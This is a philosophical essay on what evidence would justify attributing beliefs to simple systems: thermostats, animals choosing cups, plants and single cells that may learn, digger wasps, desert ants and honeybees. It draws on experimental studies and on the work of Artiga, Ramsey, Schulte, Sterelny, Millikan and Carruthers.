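Probabilities can make the demand for evidence more exact. Imagine an animal facing four cups. Ten times, it watches an experimenter put food under the blue cup, and each time it goes to that cup. Suppose it believes the food is there and wants it, and that such an animal picks the right cup with probability 0.9, since it may get distracted. The probability of ten correct choices is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the animal chooses at random, the probability is 0.25¹⁰, about one in a million. So the ten choices are about 365,000 times more probable if the animal has this belief and goal than if it chooses at random.

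This is overwhelming evidence against random choice, which hardly anyone would have defended. The serious alternative is that the animal has a habit of going to the blue cup, like Tony's habit of going to one gap in the railings. If it acquired the habit before the test, it might pick the blue cup with probability 0.9 each time. If it acquired the habit during the test, its probability of picking the blue cup would start at chance, 0.25, and might rise through 0.4, 0.55, 0.7 and 0.85 to 0.9, and stay there.

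| Rival hypothesis | Probability of ten correct choices | How many times more probable they are on the belief-and-goal hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.00000095 | 365,000 |
| Habit that forms during the test | 0.019 | 18 |
| Habit that formed before the test | 0.35 | 1 |

The ten choices don't favor belief over an established habit, because they are equally probable on both hypotheses, and ten more would not help. The experimenter has to find a situation in which the hypotheses make different predictions, for example by putting the food under the red cup. An animal that wants the food and believes it is under the red cup goes there with probability 0.9. An animal with the habit still goes to the blue cup with probability 0.9, and if it divides its remaining choices equally among the other cups, it goes to the red one with probability 1/30. Each choice of the red cup is therefore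 27 times more probable on the belief-and-goal hypothesis, and three in a row are nearly 20,000 times more probable. But the animal might go wherever the experimenter's hand has just been, and to rule that out, the experimenter has to move a hand to a cup without leaving food there. The evidence for a belief is therefore always relative to the rival explanations we have thought of.

A thermostat never gives us such a situation. One hypothesis is that it heats whenever its reading is below its setting. The other is that it believes the room is at the temperature it reads, wants the room to be at the temperature on its dial, and acts accordingly. Suppose each hypothesis allows a 1% chance that the switch will stick on each occasion. After a hundred occasions without a fault, the probability of the record is about 0.37 on both hypotheses. The two probabilities would still be equal after a thousand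 more occasions, or after any change in the room or the dial. The evidence favours neither hypothesis, so someone who prefers the switching rule must do so for some other reason, such as its brevity.

Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned this sort of comparison into a general method in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a system as a device when they specify directly which outputs it gives to which inputs, and as an agent when they specify what it is trying to optimise. They use Bayes' rule to calculate, from behaviour alone, the probability that a system is one or the other, and illustrate the method with the paths of an object moving around a small grid.

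Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. Someone who at first thought habit a thousand times likelier than belief would still favour habit by about 55 to 1 after a ratio of 18 for belief. For the thermostat the ratio is always 1, so observers keep their starting odds. Orseau and colleagues present their definition of agency as relative, and in a case like this it has to be, because the verdict depends on those odds.

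The method also penalises vague hypotheses. Suppose nobody knew beforehand which cup the animal had a habit of visiting, and all four habits were equally likely. The probability of ten visits to the blue cup, given only that the animal has *some* habit, is then about 0.09, a quarter of what it was. The probability falls in the same way on a belief-and-goal hypothesis if we don't know what the animal wants. Simplicity therefore matters because of how many different records of behaviour a hypothesis would have fitted, not because of any ranking of higher and lower faculties.

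### When a mechanism explains everything

The thermostat's tie suggests a bolder conclusion. If the switching rule already explains everything the thermostat does, perhaps it has no belief at all, rather than just none that we have evidence for. Philosophers have made this kind of argument mainly about representations in simple organisms. One of their examples, from Dretske, is a marine bacterium that can't tolerate oxygen. Its magnetosomes, which are tiny magnetic bodies, line up with the earth's magnetic field and so lead it down to water with little oxygen.

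Burge denies that states like these are representations. We can describe a magnetosome as accurate or inaccurate, but he says this "gains no empirical traction", because chemistry, magnetism and biological function already explain what the cell does. Michael Rescorla, another philosopher of mind, calls such descriptions an explanatory flourish. Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, reconstructs their reasoning as follows.

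1. A state is a representation only if supposing that it is one has some explanatory value.
2. Facts that don't involve representation, such as reliable correlations and biological functions, completely explain the states of simple organisms.
3. If such facts completely explain a state, then supposing that it is a representation has no explanatory value.
4. So the states of simple organisms are not representations.

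To motivate step 3, Artiga imagines a complete explanation of why it rained in Paris last Monday that includes the position of every cloud and the forces acting on it. Adding that God wanted it to rain would not improve the explanation.

Artiga accepts step 2, as he must, because teleosemantics is meant to explain content by functions and other facts that don't involve content. He rejects step 3, which holds only if the two explanations are independent. God's wishes are independent of the clouds. But a chemist who explains the freezing of a pond by the behaviour of H₂O molecules has not shown that water had nothing to do with it, because the water *is* the H₂O. Likewise, if being a representation just is having certain functions, an explanation by functions doesn't exclude representations.

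This reply is correct, and even without it the exclusion argument proves too much. Neuroscientists may one day completely explain every step I take towards the cookies in terms of nerve cells. If such an explanation left no room for content, people wouldn't have beliefs either. Some philosophers accept something close to this for parts of the brain. Heemskerk (2025) reports in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* that Frances Egan argues that the mathematical function a brain structure computes is enough to explain a capacity, and that talk of content only helps us follow the explanation. Heemskerk argues that content is a genuine part of some explanations in neuroscience. Anyone who uses the exclusion argument to deny that bacteria have beliefs needs a reason not to apply it to people.

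A defender of success semantics could reply, as Artiga does, that if having the content p just is causing behaviour that succeeds if and only if p, then explaining a thermostat by its mechanism doesn't exclude explaining it by content. But the critic doubts this identity. Artiga acknowledges that whether the exclusion argument works depends on whether teleosemantics is true, so the argument doesn't advance the debate. He has shown that it doesn't refute the liberal view, but he hasn't given anyone outside the theory a reason to accept that view.

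### William Ramsey's receptors

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the present-day philosopher William Ramsey (not Frank Ramsey) makes a different objection, which concerns the role that simple detectors play. He argues that a state that some condition reliably triggers, and that reliably triggers something else, is only a link in a causal chain. When someone pulls the trigger of a gun, the firing pin moves and sets off the cartridge, but we don't need to say that the pin represents the pulling of the trigger. Ramsey isn't objecting that a purely causal account of simple detectors is available, since one is available for any computer too.

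Ramsey asks how any supposed representation serves as one in its system, and he calls this the job description challenge. He thinks maps and other structures that a creature can use as models meet the challenge. He thinks the symbols inside an adding machine meet it too, because we can't understand the machine as adding unless we take them to stand for numbers.

In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga tries to use the adding machine example against Ramsey. His own example is a cricket that escapes from bats. It has hearing organs on its front legs with 60 to 70 receptor cells, about a quarter of which respond best to high frequencies, including the ultrasound that bats emit. These cells drive a nerve cell called AN2, whose firing is necessary and sufficient to make the cricket steer away. Artiga argues that to understand how the cricket avoids predators, we have to take the receptors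 to stand for ultrasound and AN2 to stand for bats, just as we have to take the machine's symbols to stand for numbers.

The adding machine and the cricket are less alike than this suggests. Numbers have no causal effects, so an adding machine can only deal with them through symbols. Bats do affect the cricket, because their sounds excite AN2, which makes it turn. We have to mention bats to explain why turning saves the cricket's life, but we also have to mention burglars to explain why doors have locks, and a lock doesn't represent burglars. So Ramsey's complaint still applies to the cricket.

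It does less well against a robot that Artiga borrows from Nicholas Shea. The robot travels along a line, slows down near a certain point and stops there. One component registers the distance travelled, another subtracts this from a fixed number to give the distance left, and a third sets the speed of the wheels accordingly. Suppose the point is 10 metres away and an error makes the first component register 8 metres when the robot has covered 7. The second component then gives 2 metres instead of 3, and the robot stops a metre short. We explain both its usual success and this failure by saying what each component is supposed to keep track of and which of them is wrong. That is close to Papineau's pattern, in which truth explains success.

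Shea requires that a system produce its results in response to a range of inputs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this requirement, while one that also closes them when the light changes just passes. Artiga doubts that the requirement matters to explanation, since a less versatile system may still succeed by using information. He is probably right. The robot is still a better case than the cricket, but that is because its states combine, not because it has many inputs.

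### Ants that carry out their dead

Some ants remove dead nestmates from the nest, and Artiga uses them to answer an argument by Kim Sterelny. Argentine ants carry chemicals that prompt other ants to remove them, but while alive they also produce chemicals that mask these. When researchers put extracts of dead ants on live pupae, workers carried 90% of the pupae to the refuse pile. Sterelny contrasts ants like these with the piping plover, a shorebird that uses a display to lead predators away from its chicks, taking account of the intruder's distance, direction and apparent threat. Sterelny would credit the plover with representations and not the ant, because the plover responds to danger, which may show itself in many ways, while the ant responds to a chemical, whether or not there is a corpse.

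Artiga replies that corpses explain the ants' behaviour in a general way too. If the ancestors of these ants had detected the dead by some other cue, the ants would still remove corpses today, and other species do use different cues. The behaviour is for removing the dead, and we can describe all these species together by saying that they represent dead nestmates.

That is true of ants as a group, but the difference Sterelny noticed is between individuals. A plover will respond today to a predator that approaches from a new direction, while an ant will go on carrying live pupae to the refuse pile. Artiga objects that if we consider only what an individual would do, we may have to deny that people have certain innate representations. Experiments suggest that five-month-old babies are sensitive to pictures with a spider's general shape, and such a picture would set off the baby's spider detector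 with no spider present. A critic could accept this and still say that the detector alone isn't a belief about spiders. An adult's belief that there is a spider in the bath differs because she can arrive at it by being told and can act on it by fetching a glass.

We also don't need representations to describe the ant species together, because the function of removing corpses is common to all of them, whatever cue they use. And if Artiga is right that talking about this function is already talking about content, then calling it content tells us nothing more about the ants.

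### Schulte's challenge

Schulte (2019), in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism*, replies that the exclusion argument is not the real explanatory challenge to liberal views, and that Artiga's 2016 defence does not meet the real one. A challenge could survive even if explanations by content needn't compete with explanations by mechanism, because they may still add nothing to our understanding. The liberal has to point to something that we understand better once we call a state a representation.

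Artiga's later paper tries to do this. He considers an objection, which he credits to Schulte, that we lose nothing by describing only the causal path from stimulus to behaviour. He replies in part that such a description can't explain the moth's flight into the scented trap. He also argues that treating AN2's activity as a representation led scientists to ask which part of it carries the message. They found that short bursts of firing predict the cricket's turn, and isolated spikes don't. But a physiologist who only wanted to know what makes crickets turn would have had the same reason to look.

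So Artiga answers the exclusion argument, but Schulte is right that this isn't enough. For crickets and ants, talking about representations adds little, because function and mechanism already provide nearly all of the explanation. It adds more for a system like Shea's robot, because several states contribute separately to one result and any of them may be wrong.

In *Perceptual representations*, Schulte (2015) argues that a teleosemantic theory needn't be as liberal as Burge charges if it requires perceptual constancies of the kind Burge describes. Ward (2026) looks for the explanatory gain in states that direct what a system does, such as the bacterium's signal to keep running. On this view, such a state is a representation only if it helps explain how the system reaches a particular outcome under varying conditions and isn't tied to any one piece of behaviour. The run signal only prolongs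 runs, so it seems to fail this test.

All these proposals concern representations, and a believer presumably needs more. But even for beliefs, explanatory value is a poor definition if we consider only what a system has actually done. A woman lying still in the dark may believe that it is Tuesday, although we don't need that belief to explain anything she is doing. The test should be whether she would do things we could explain only by that belief, such as putting the bins out if someone reminded her that Tuesday is collection day. The thermostat fails even this test, because its switching rule would predict anything it did.

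## Plants and single cells that may learn

Dretske's learning requirement excludes both the thermostat and *E. coli*. But some biologists claim that certain plants and single cells learn. If they are right, the requirement admits organisms that most people would be just as unwilling to call believers as *E. coli*.

### Counting touches in the Venus flytrap

The Venus flytrap catches insects between two leaf lobes with six sensory hairs in total. Bending a hair sets off an action potential, a brief electrical pulse like those in nerves. *A single touch can provide sufficient mechanical stimulation to trigger Venus flytrap closure* describes how a second pulse within about 30 seconds usually makes the trap snap shut. Further pulses from the struggling prey make the plant produce a hormone that seals the trap and starts digestion. Böhm and colleagues (2016) suggest that the plant uses the number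 of pulses to estimate how large and nourishing its prey is.

The plant must retain the first pulse to respond to the second. *Biological computation* describes how it might do this without neurons, by building up electrical charge until it reaches a threshold. This is memory, because a past event changes what the plant does now. But it isn't learning, because the rule connecting touches to closing stays the same. A trap that has caught several flies still closes on the second pulse. Even if a shadow always fell across the trap before a fly arrived, nobody would expect the trap to start closing at shadows.

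A learner can also be said to follow a fixed rule, if the rule is long enough. Pavlov's dogs, for example, salivated at any sound that had regularly come before food. But under this rule, unlike the flytrap's, the animal's experience determines what triggers the response.

In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) start by defining learning broadly as any lasting, adaptive change in an organism's behaviour that results from its experience. They point out that this definition also covers maturation and changes of motivation. Researchers therefore usually look for something more specific, such as habituation or association. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated, harmless stimulus, as when we stop noticing a ticking clock. Association, which Pavlov studied, occurs when a stimulus that at first had no effect comes to produce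 a response because it regularly precedes something that matters to the animal.

### Mimosas that stop folding their leaves

*Mimosa pudica* folds its leaves when disturbed. In 2014 the biologist Monica Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped potted mimosas about 15 centimetres. The leaves folded at first, but after several drops they began to stay open. The effect was stronger in plants grown in dim light, where the light lost by folding matters more. Some plants still kept their leaves open when dropped again after a month without drops.

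A leaf that has just folded many times might stop because it is exhausted. To test this, the researchers shook plants that no longer responded to being dropped, and their leaves folded. Critics replied that this did not rule out fatigue, because a tired leaf might still respond to a stronger disturbance. A better test would use two disturbances that fresh plants respond to equally, and habituate some plants to each. If each group then stopped responding only to the disturbance it was used to, fatigue could not be the reason. The month-long effect is hard to explain by fatigue, unless the drops did lasting damage.

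### Peas in a maze

Learning by association would be more impressive. In *Learning by Association in Plants* (2016), Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues grew pea seedlings in the dark inside Y-shaped tubes. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew down one arm of the Y for 90 minutes. An hour after the fan started, a blue light came on for an hour, in the same arm as the fan for some seedlings and in the opposite arm for others. The researchers kept switching the arms, so only the fan predicted where the light would be.

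On the fourth day, when the seedlings were about to reach the fork, 26 of them got the fan without the light. The researchers placed the fan so that a seedling that had learned what the fan predicted would grow away from where the light had last been. The other 19 seedlings got neither fan nor light, and all of them grew towards where the light had last been. Of the seedlings with the fan, 62% grew towards the fan if it had come from the same side as the light, and 69% grew away from it if the two had come from opposite sides.

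Gagliano and colleagues call this the first unequivocal evidence of association in plants, but a draught may instead disrupt growth towards the last light, so that seedlings end up in either arm at random and about half appear to have learned. The percentages amount to 17 seedlings out of 26, and at least that many would appear to have learned by chance about 8% of the time. An earlier pilot showed that the fan neither attracts nor repels seedlings when both arms are lit, but it did not show that the fan leaves their response to a past light unchanged. A second experiment adds some support for learning, since most of the seedlings trained during their daytime again grew towards the fan.

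Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the main experiment with about four times as many seedlings, 103 with the fan and 100 without. He had an independent observer score the plants in random order, whereas one of the two experimenters had scored them in the original study. He found no significant difference between the two groups. But the seedlings without the fan grew towards the last light only slightly more often than away from it, so the untrained response was also missing, or nearly so.

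Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) focused on this in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*. Pavlov's dogs always salivated at food, they argued, and nobody could have trained them with it otherwise. They suggested that light had leaked between Markel's mazes, which stood close together in a small cabinet, whereas their own had stood about 20 centimetres apart in a dark room.

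Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, compared images of the two set-ups and argued that most of the apparent difference in brightness came from the cameras. He found the original result the more surprising of the two. Seedlings of thale cress, a common laboratory plant, barely begin to bend after an hour of light, and the peas had already had hours of light from one side before their last hour of light from the other. Yet in the original study every untreated seedling grew towards the side that was lit last.

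A light that does not reliably steer seedlings is a poor way to train them, so Markel's result is weak evidence that peas can't learn by association. It is better evidence that the original procedure doesn't work as described. He also had to use a different variety of pea, and he accepts that the original one may respond more strongly to light. Associative learning in peas therefore remains unconfirmed. The evidence for other plants is no better. *Debunking a myth* cites a review of older studies, mostly from the 1960s, which found that nobody had replicated any of the positive results.

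### Learning in single cells

The evidence for habituation is much stronger in *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism. *Stentor* anchors itself and filters food from the water. When something jolts it, it contracts into a ball and can't feed until it extends again. If the jolts continue, it stops contracting.

Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026) investigated how the cell habituates in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*. Their results suggest that it chemically modifies the receptors that detect the jolts, probably switching them off, and that it must make new proteins to forget. The receptor modification resembles the way *E. coli* adapts to a steady concentration of a chemical. If that is all habituation involves, it is a rather small step beyond a bacterium's memory.

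The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell with many nuclei, provides a similar case. In a 2016 experiment from Audrey Dussutour's laboratory in Toulouse, slime moulds had to reach food by crossing a bridge treated with quinine or caffeine, which they avoid. They hesitated at first, but after several days they crossed about as fast as on an untreated bridge. Those used to quinine still hesitated at caffeine, and vice versa, a pattern that fatigue would not produce.

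In discussing associative learning, Gershman and colleagues return to the work of Beatrice Gelber, an American psychologist who trained *Paramecium* in the 1950s. Gelber repeatedly dipped a wire into a culture of the cells for 15 seconds, and on every third dip she coated it with bacteria, which *Paramecium* eats. After training, more of the cells clung to a clean wire than before. Cells exposed only to clean wires showed no such increase. Gelber later found that the effect could last up to 12 hours and that it disappeared in the dark.

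Donald Jensen, another psychologist, objected that bacteria from the wire could have made the cells more inclined to cling to any surface. Gelber's clean-wire group can't rule this out, because it never got any bacteria. Testing the objection would require a group that received just as many bacteria, but at other times and away from the wire. Similarly, other researchers paired vibration with electric shocks, but *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* notes that their experiment did not rule out that the shocks alone made *Paramecium* more responsive.

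Gershman and colleagues argue that critics have often held reports of learning in single cells to a stricter standard than experiments with the expected result. In the early twentieth century, Herbert Jennings reported that the single-celled *Stentor* responds to repeated irritation in a series of different ways, first bending away and finally letting go of its anchor. Later researchers failed to reproduce this and discredited him, but they had used a different species. Recent work with the species he used has supported Jennings.

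The latest claim of associative learning comes from a 2026 preprint by Doan and colleagues in Gershman's own group. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes the procedure. The researchers gave dishes of *Stentor* a weak tap, which makes few cells contract, and a strong tap one second later, repeating the pair every 45 seconds. The number of cells contracting at the weak tap rose over the early pairs and then fell. Gershman says that weak taps alone do not produce this rise, according to Rambler's Russian news report *Одноклеточный организм без мозга оказался способен к условным рефлексам*.

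That comparison is necessary but not enough, because strong taps might make the cells contract at anything for a while. To rule this out, some cells must receive just as many strong taps, but at times unrelated to the weak ones. If their response to the weak tap rises as much as that of the paired cells, the rise is not evidence that the cells associated the two taps. The later decline is less of a problem. Cells that learned to expect the strong tap could still get used to both taps, since neither harms them.

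### Does habituation meet Dretske's requirement?

On success semantics, a state can have content without any learning. When an untrained *Stentor* contracts, it stops feeding, which is worthwhile only if the jolt comes from something dangerous. So the state that makes it contract would be about danger. After twenty harmless taps, staying extended is worthwhile only if the next tap is harmless too, so Ramsey's formula also gives the habituated state a content.

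Dretske also requires that a state come to control a movement because of what the state indicates. In a habituating cell, repetition weakens an existing connection between taps and contracting, and this can happen whether or not the taps indicate anything further. To test whether it matters what the taps indicate, one could give two groups of cells the same number of taps and follow them with something harmful in only one group. If both groups stopped contracting at the same rate, repetition alone would explain the change. If the harmed group kept contracting, its cells would be responding to what the taps predict, which is association.

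The slime mould's habituation is more selective than this, because it distinguishes quinine from caffeine. But selectivity concerns which stimulus the cell has got used to, not what the stimulus indicates. So habituation falls short of Dretske's requirement, at least in the cases biologists understand best. The gap looks wider still in *Engineering Basal Cognition*, which examines how simple a genetic circuit can be and still habituate.

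The pea experiment is well designed to meet the requirement. The fan should attract seedlings that were trained with the fan and light on the same side, and repel those trained with them on opposite sides. If seedlings really behave this way, the fan's effect on their growth depends on what it indicated during training. Dretske would then have no reason to deny that they have beliefs, or at least what Stich calls proto-beliefs. The belief would have been false on the test day, because no light came from either arm.

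### Where learning would put the line

If better experiments confirm associative learning in peas or *Stentor*, anyone who chose the learning requirement only because it excluded plants would have to give it up or add to it. Someone persuaded by Dretske's argument about structuring causes should instead accept that the organism has beliefs. That position is consistent, but it makes the liberality objection no easier to answer, because the requirement would still exclude thermostats and newly hatched chicks with inborn aversions while including a seedling that has learned to grow towards a fan.

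Requiring associative learning might also let in electronic components. *Multifunctional synaptic learning and neuromorphic computing using crystalline TiOx/NiOx heterojunction-based memory devices* (2026) describes one that researchers conditioned like Pavlov's dogs, using paired voltage pulses. The component does not need food, and nothing counts as success for it. Success semantics therefore gives its state no content, and a defender can exclude it by requiring a goal as well as learning. That requirement does not exclude peas, which need light.

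Using association to decide which organisms have representations would also be circular if we define association in terms of representations. *The New Associationism* (2026) quotes the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who defines associative learning broadly as forming a link "between representations of events". On that definition, we would have to know that *Stentor* represents taps before we could say that it associates them. Experimenters avoid this problem by defining association through behaviour, but then a positive result shows only that behaviour has changed in a certain way.

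If the experiments fail instead, the requirement excludes these organisms, but only for now. A failure with one cue, one variety of pea and one kind of light leaves open whether another combination would work, as Jennings's critics found out with *Stentor*. A boundary can reasonably depend on discoveries, and zoologists had to examine whales to find out that they are mammals. But the reasons for grouping mammals together did not depend on whether whales were included. Anyone who would stay confident that peas have no beliefs, whatever happened in the maze, must have some difference other than learning in mind.

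One candidate is the range of things an organism can do with what it has learned. Even if a pea seedling learns that the fan predicts light, we have only seen it use this information to grow into one arm of a tube. A rat that learned that the fan predicts food might run to the fan when hungry, ignore it when full, or take another route if something blocked the path.

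## Digger wasps and desert ants: flexible behaviour and stored information

A rat that uses one piece of information in several ways is behaving flexibly, and many philosophers treat flexibility as a mark of a mind. Their favourite example of inflexibility is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket, drags it to the burrow where her young will feed on it, and leaves it on the threshold while she goes inside, apparently to check the burrow. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and goes in to check again. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 account, this happened forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

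Dennett came back to this story for thirty years, and the writer Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. The story seems to show that the wasp's first inspection did not leave her with a belief that the burrow was clear, since she would then have had no reason to inspect it again a minute later. Even Carruthers (2004), who argues in *On Being Simple Minded* that some insects have beliefs, tells the story as fact.

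### What the wasps did

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported it in 1879. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times. But when he repeated the test on another colony of the same species, the wasps seized the cricket by its antennae after two or three repetitions and dragged it into the burrow. A third colony behaved like the first. Fabre believed that God had given each species fixed instincts, and treated the quicker wasps as exceptions.

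Around 1900 the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a wasp of another species on three days. She pulled her grasshopper straight in after four repetitions on the first two days and after seven on the last. Wooldridge probably took the story from a popular science book that gives the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but he left their result out.

Later results were just as mixed. In the most systematic study, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps went back inside every time, ten dragged the prey in before the end, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

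Rigidity now looks like a poor test of belief. If getting stuck in the loop showed that a wasp had no beliefs, twelve of Brockmann's wasps would have none while ten others of the same species might have some, which seems implausible. Breaking out of the loop isn't strong evidence of belief either, because a wasp's tendency to go inside may wear off, just as *Stentor* stops contracting after enough harmless taps.

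Repeating the visit can also be sensible. The German biologist Walter Teschner pointed out in 1959 that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so that they come out head first and can grip the prey. They would have to learn a new movement to skip it. Brockmann thought that the repeated visits help because prey easily gets stuck in the burrow. For either reason, a wasp that knew her burrow was clear might still go in every time.

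Besides, one rigid routine tells us little about the rest of an animal's behaviour. As Carruthers says, people sneeze and cough in fixed ways too. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends got a caterpillar-hunting wasp to repeat her visit up to twenty times before she gave it up. Yet a wasp of this species looks after several nests at once. She visits each one without a caterpillar, and what she finds there affects how many caterpillars she brings for the rest of that day and even the next. Baerends showed this with plaster nests whose contents he could change. So the wasp that keeps repeating her visit also stores information about several nests and acts on it hours later.

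Keijzer suggests that the story has lasted partly because of how people tell agents from mere things. In one experiment he describes, moving shapes that usually looked alive stopped looking alive when the viewer could start the display at will. The wasp may likewise seem mindless once an experimenter can control her. If he is right, we should trust our intuitions about thermostats a little less, since we control them completely, but that wouldn't show that thermostats have beliefs.

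### How a desert ant gets home

The wasp's nests are a reason to look at what an animal stores rather than how often it repeats itself. The best-studied case is *Cataglyphis fortis*, an ant that forages alone on the salt pans of Tunisia. It wanders for a hundred metres or more over ground with almost no landmarks, and when it finds food it runs home in a nearly straight line. It does this by path integration, keeping a running total of the direction and length of each stretch of its journey.

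Suppose that an ant takes n strides of length s, and that θ₁ to θₙ are the directions of the strides, as angles from due east. Its position relative to the nest is then:

- s × (cos θ₁ + … + cos θₙ) to the east;
- s × (sin θ₁ + … + sin θₙ) to the north.

Biologists call the distance and direction from an ant straight back to its nest the home vector. An ant that has gone 30 metres east and then 40 metres north is 50 metres from its nest, which lies to the south-west. The ant gets its directions mainly from the pattern of light in the sky. Müller and Wehner (1988) showed in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis* that the ant calculates the home vector by an approximation that produces small, regular errors, for instance after a route with one sharp turn.

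Moving an ant shows that it relies on this total. Collett, Collett and Wehner (1999), in *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, trained ants to walk along a 15-metre channel to food, then carried them from the feeder to distant open ground. The ants ran parallel to the channel, as if nobody had moved them. After an average of about 11 metres, they began to search in spirals for the nest, which was elsewhere.

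### Ants on stilts and stumps

In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested whether ants measure distance by their steps. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel to a feeder and caught them there. They then glued pig bristles to the legs of some ants as stilts and shortened the legs of others. Each ant got a piece of food and started home along a second channel, and the researchers noted where it stopped running straight and began to search.

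| Legs | Altered at the feeder | Altered before the whole trip |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.20 m | |
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

These are median distances for 25 ants in each group. Ants whose legs changed at the feeder took roughly the right number of steps, but the steps were the wrong length. When the same ants later walked out to the feeder on their altered legs, the errors almost disappeared, because the steps were equally long both ways. A measure based on time would not explain the errors, since the ants on stilts walked slightly slower than normal ants and should have stopped short.

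The experiment is good evidence that steps matter, but the change in step length only partly explains the size of the overshoot. High-speed film showed that stilts lengthened the stride by only about 14%, from 13.0 to 14.8 millimetres, which would carry an ant about 11.6 metres. The researchers raised their prediction to 14.25 metres by assuming that ants on stilts ran much faster than the speed they had measured.

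The same team's follow-up, *The desert ant odometer* (2007), describes a mechanism that adjusts for stride length and walking speed. If this is right, the ant isn't simply counting strides. Its estimate of distance stays about right when it speeds up and its strides get longer, which is a small constancy of the sort that Burge requires for perception. The mechanism evidently can't adjust for the extra length of a bristle glued to the ant's leg.

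### What the home vector says

Success semantics gives the home vector a definite content. An ant at the feeder is trying to reach its nest, and its home vector makes it run a certain distance in a certain direction. The run succeeds if it ends at the nest. So in an ant with normal legs, the content is that the nest is about 10 metres away in that direction, which is true. In the ant on stilts, the content is that the nest is about 15 metres away, and in the ant on stumps that it is about 6 metres away, both of which are false.

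A critic might say that the ant on stilts has a true belief because its state still means "10 metres", and that the stilts are an obstacle like the glue under Brandom's glass. But an ant that walks both out and back on stilts takes fewer steps to reach the feeder, so it stores a total that would mean only about 7 metres to an ant with normal legs, judging by the size of the overshoot. If we keep fixing the content by normal legs, this ant is wrong about where its nest is, even though it gets home every time. On success semantics, the ant is right, which is much more natural.

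We also need to know that the ant's goal is the nest. If its goal were only to run until the total reached zero, it would always succeed and the state could never be false. The thermostat whose sensor read two degrees low raised the same problem, and its behaviour didn't settle it. The ant's behaviour helps, because when the total reaches zero and there is no nest, the ant keeps moving in wider and wider loops, and goes in when it finds the entrance.

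The search also makes the content less exact than "10 metres", because an ant whose vector is off by a metre will usually still get home. *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants* reports that ants returning from further away search more widely, which makes sense because errors build up along the way. Ramsey's Principle covers only full beliefs, and the ant's state seems closer to a best guess with a margin of error.

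### Sterelny's requirements and Millikan's two-faced signals

A state can have definite content, true or false, without being a belief. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Kim Sterelny sets three further conditions. The animal should track the relevant feature of the world by several cues. It should be able to respond to that feature in many ways. The state that tracks the feature should also be decoupled, meaning that its function is not to produce any particular behaviour.

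Sterelny has a good reason for requiring all this. Other animals gain by hiding and giving false signals, so an animal that relies on one cue is easy to fool. The best response to a predator or rival also varies between occasions. An animal facing these problems does better if it keeps track of how things are and works out its response separately, so flexibility is a reason for it to have beliefs as well as a sign that it does.

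The ant meets the first requirement fairly well. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues 2024) reports that the ant works out direction from the sky, the earth's magnetic field and the wind, and distance from its strides and the flow of the ground past its eyes. The other two requirements are harder for it to meet, because the home vector looks like an instruction to run home.

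Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe and direct, are meant for such cases. One of her examples is the honeybee's dance, which both indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there. Millikan thinks that states of this kind came before beliefs and desires. A purely descriptive state guides behaviour only when combined with a separate state that sets a goal, and an animal needs some way of combining them. The home vector of an ant on its way back with food fits her account, since the same state represents the direction of the nest and makes the ant run that way. Whether the ant also has something more like a belief depends on whether the stored information is ever used for another goal.

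### Carruthers's bees

Carruthers argues that honeybees pass this test. In his view, a mind needs belief states and desire states that are really distinct, have structured contents and work together to select actions. It isn't enough that we can interpret the animal as having them. Neither innate routines like the wasp's nor habits meet this requirement.

Suppose a bee has stored the information that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive. If it is at the hive and wants nectar, it flies 200 metres north. If it is at the nectar and wants to go home, it flies 200 metres south. It can also dance, which is a different kind of action from flying. Bees don't dance even for rich nectar if it is too far away, and bees watching a dance ignore it if the distance is too great, so the stored distance has to combine with how good the food is.

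The alternative is that a bee has a separate routine for each job, such as leaving the hive, returning to it and dancing. Carruthers counts at least five, and each would have to work out the same directions and distances separately. He finds this wildly implausible. He is right that sharing the information would be more efficient, but evolution doesn't always find the most efficient design, so the argument needs experimental support.

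Carruthers also considers an objection based on the British philosopher Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint, which holds that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. Bees relate nectar to the hive and pollen to the hive, but perhaps never nectar to pollen. Carruthers replies that bees may simply have no use for such thoughts, just as people seldom consider whether mountains are harder to eat than rocks. This reply is too quick, because we can think about eating mountains as soon as someone raises the question, whereas Carruthers himself allows that bees may be unable to work out the relation between two landmarks.

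### Does the home vector have only one use?

Carruthers suspects that his conclusion holds for all insects that navigate. For desert ants, the obvious objection is that the home vector does nothing but bring the ant home. Research on the ants gives three reasons to doubt this.

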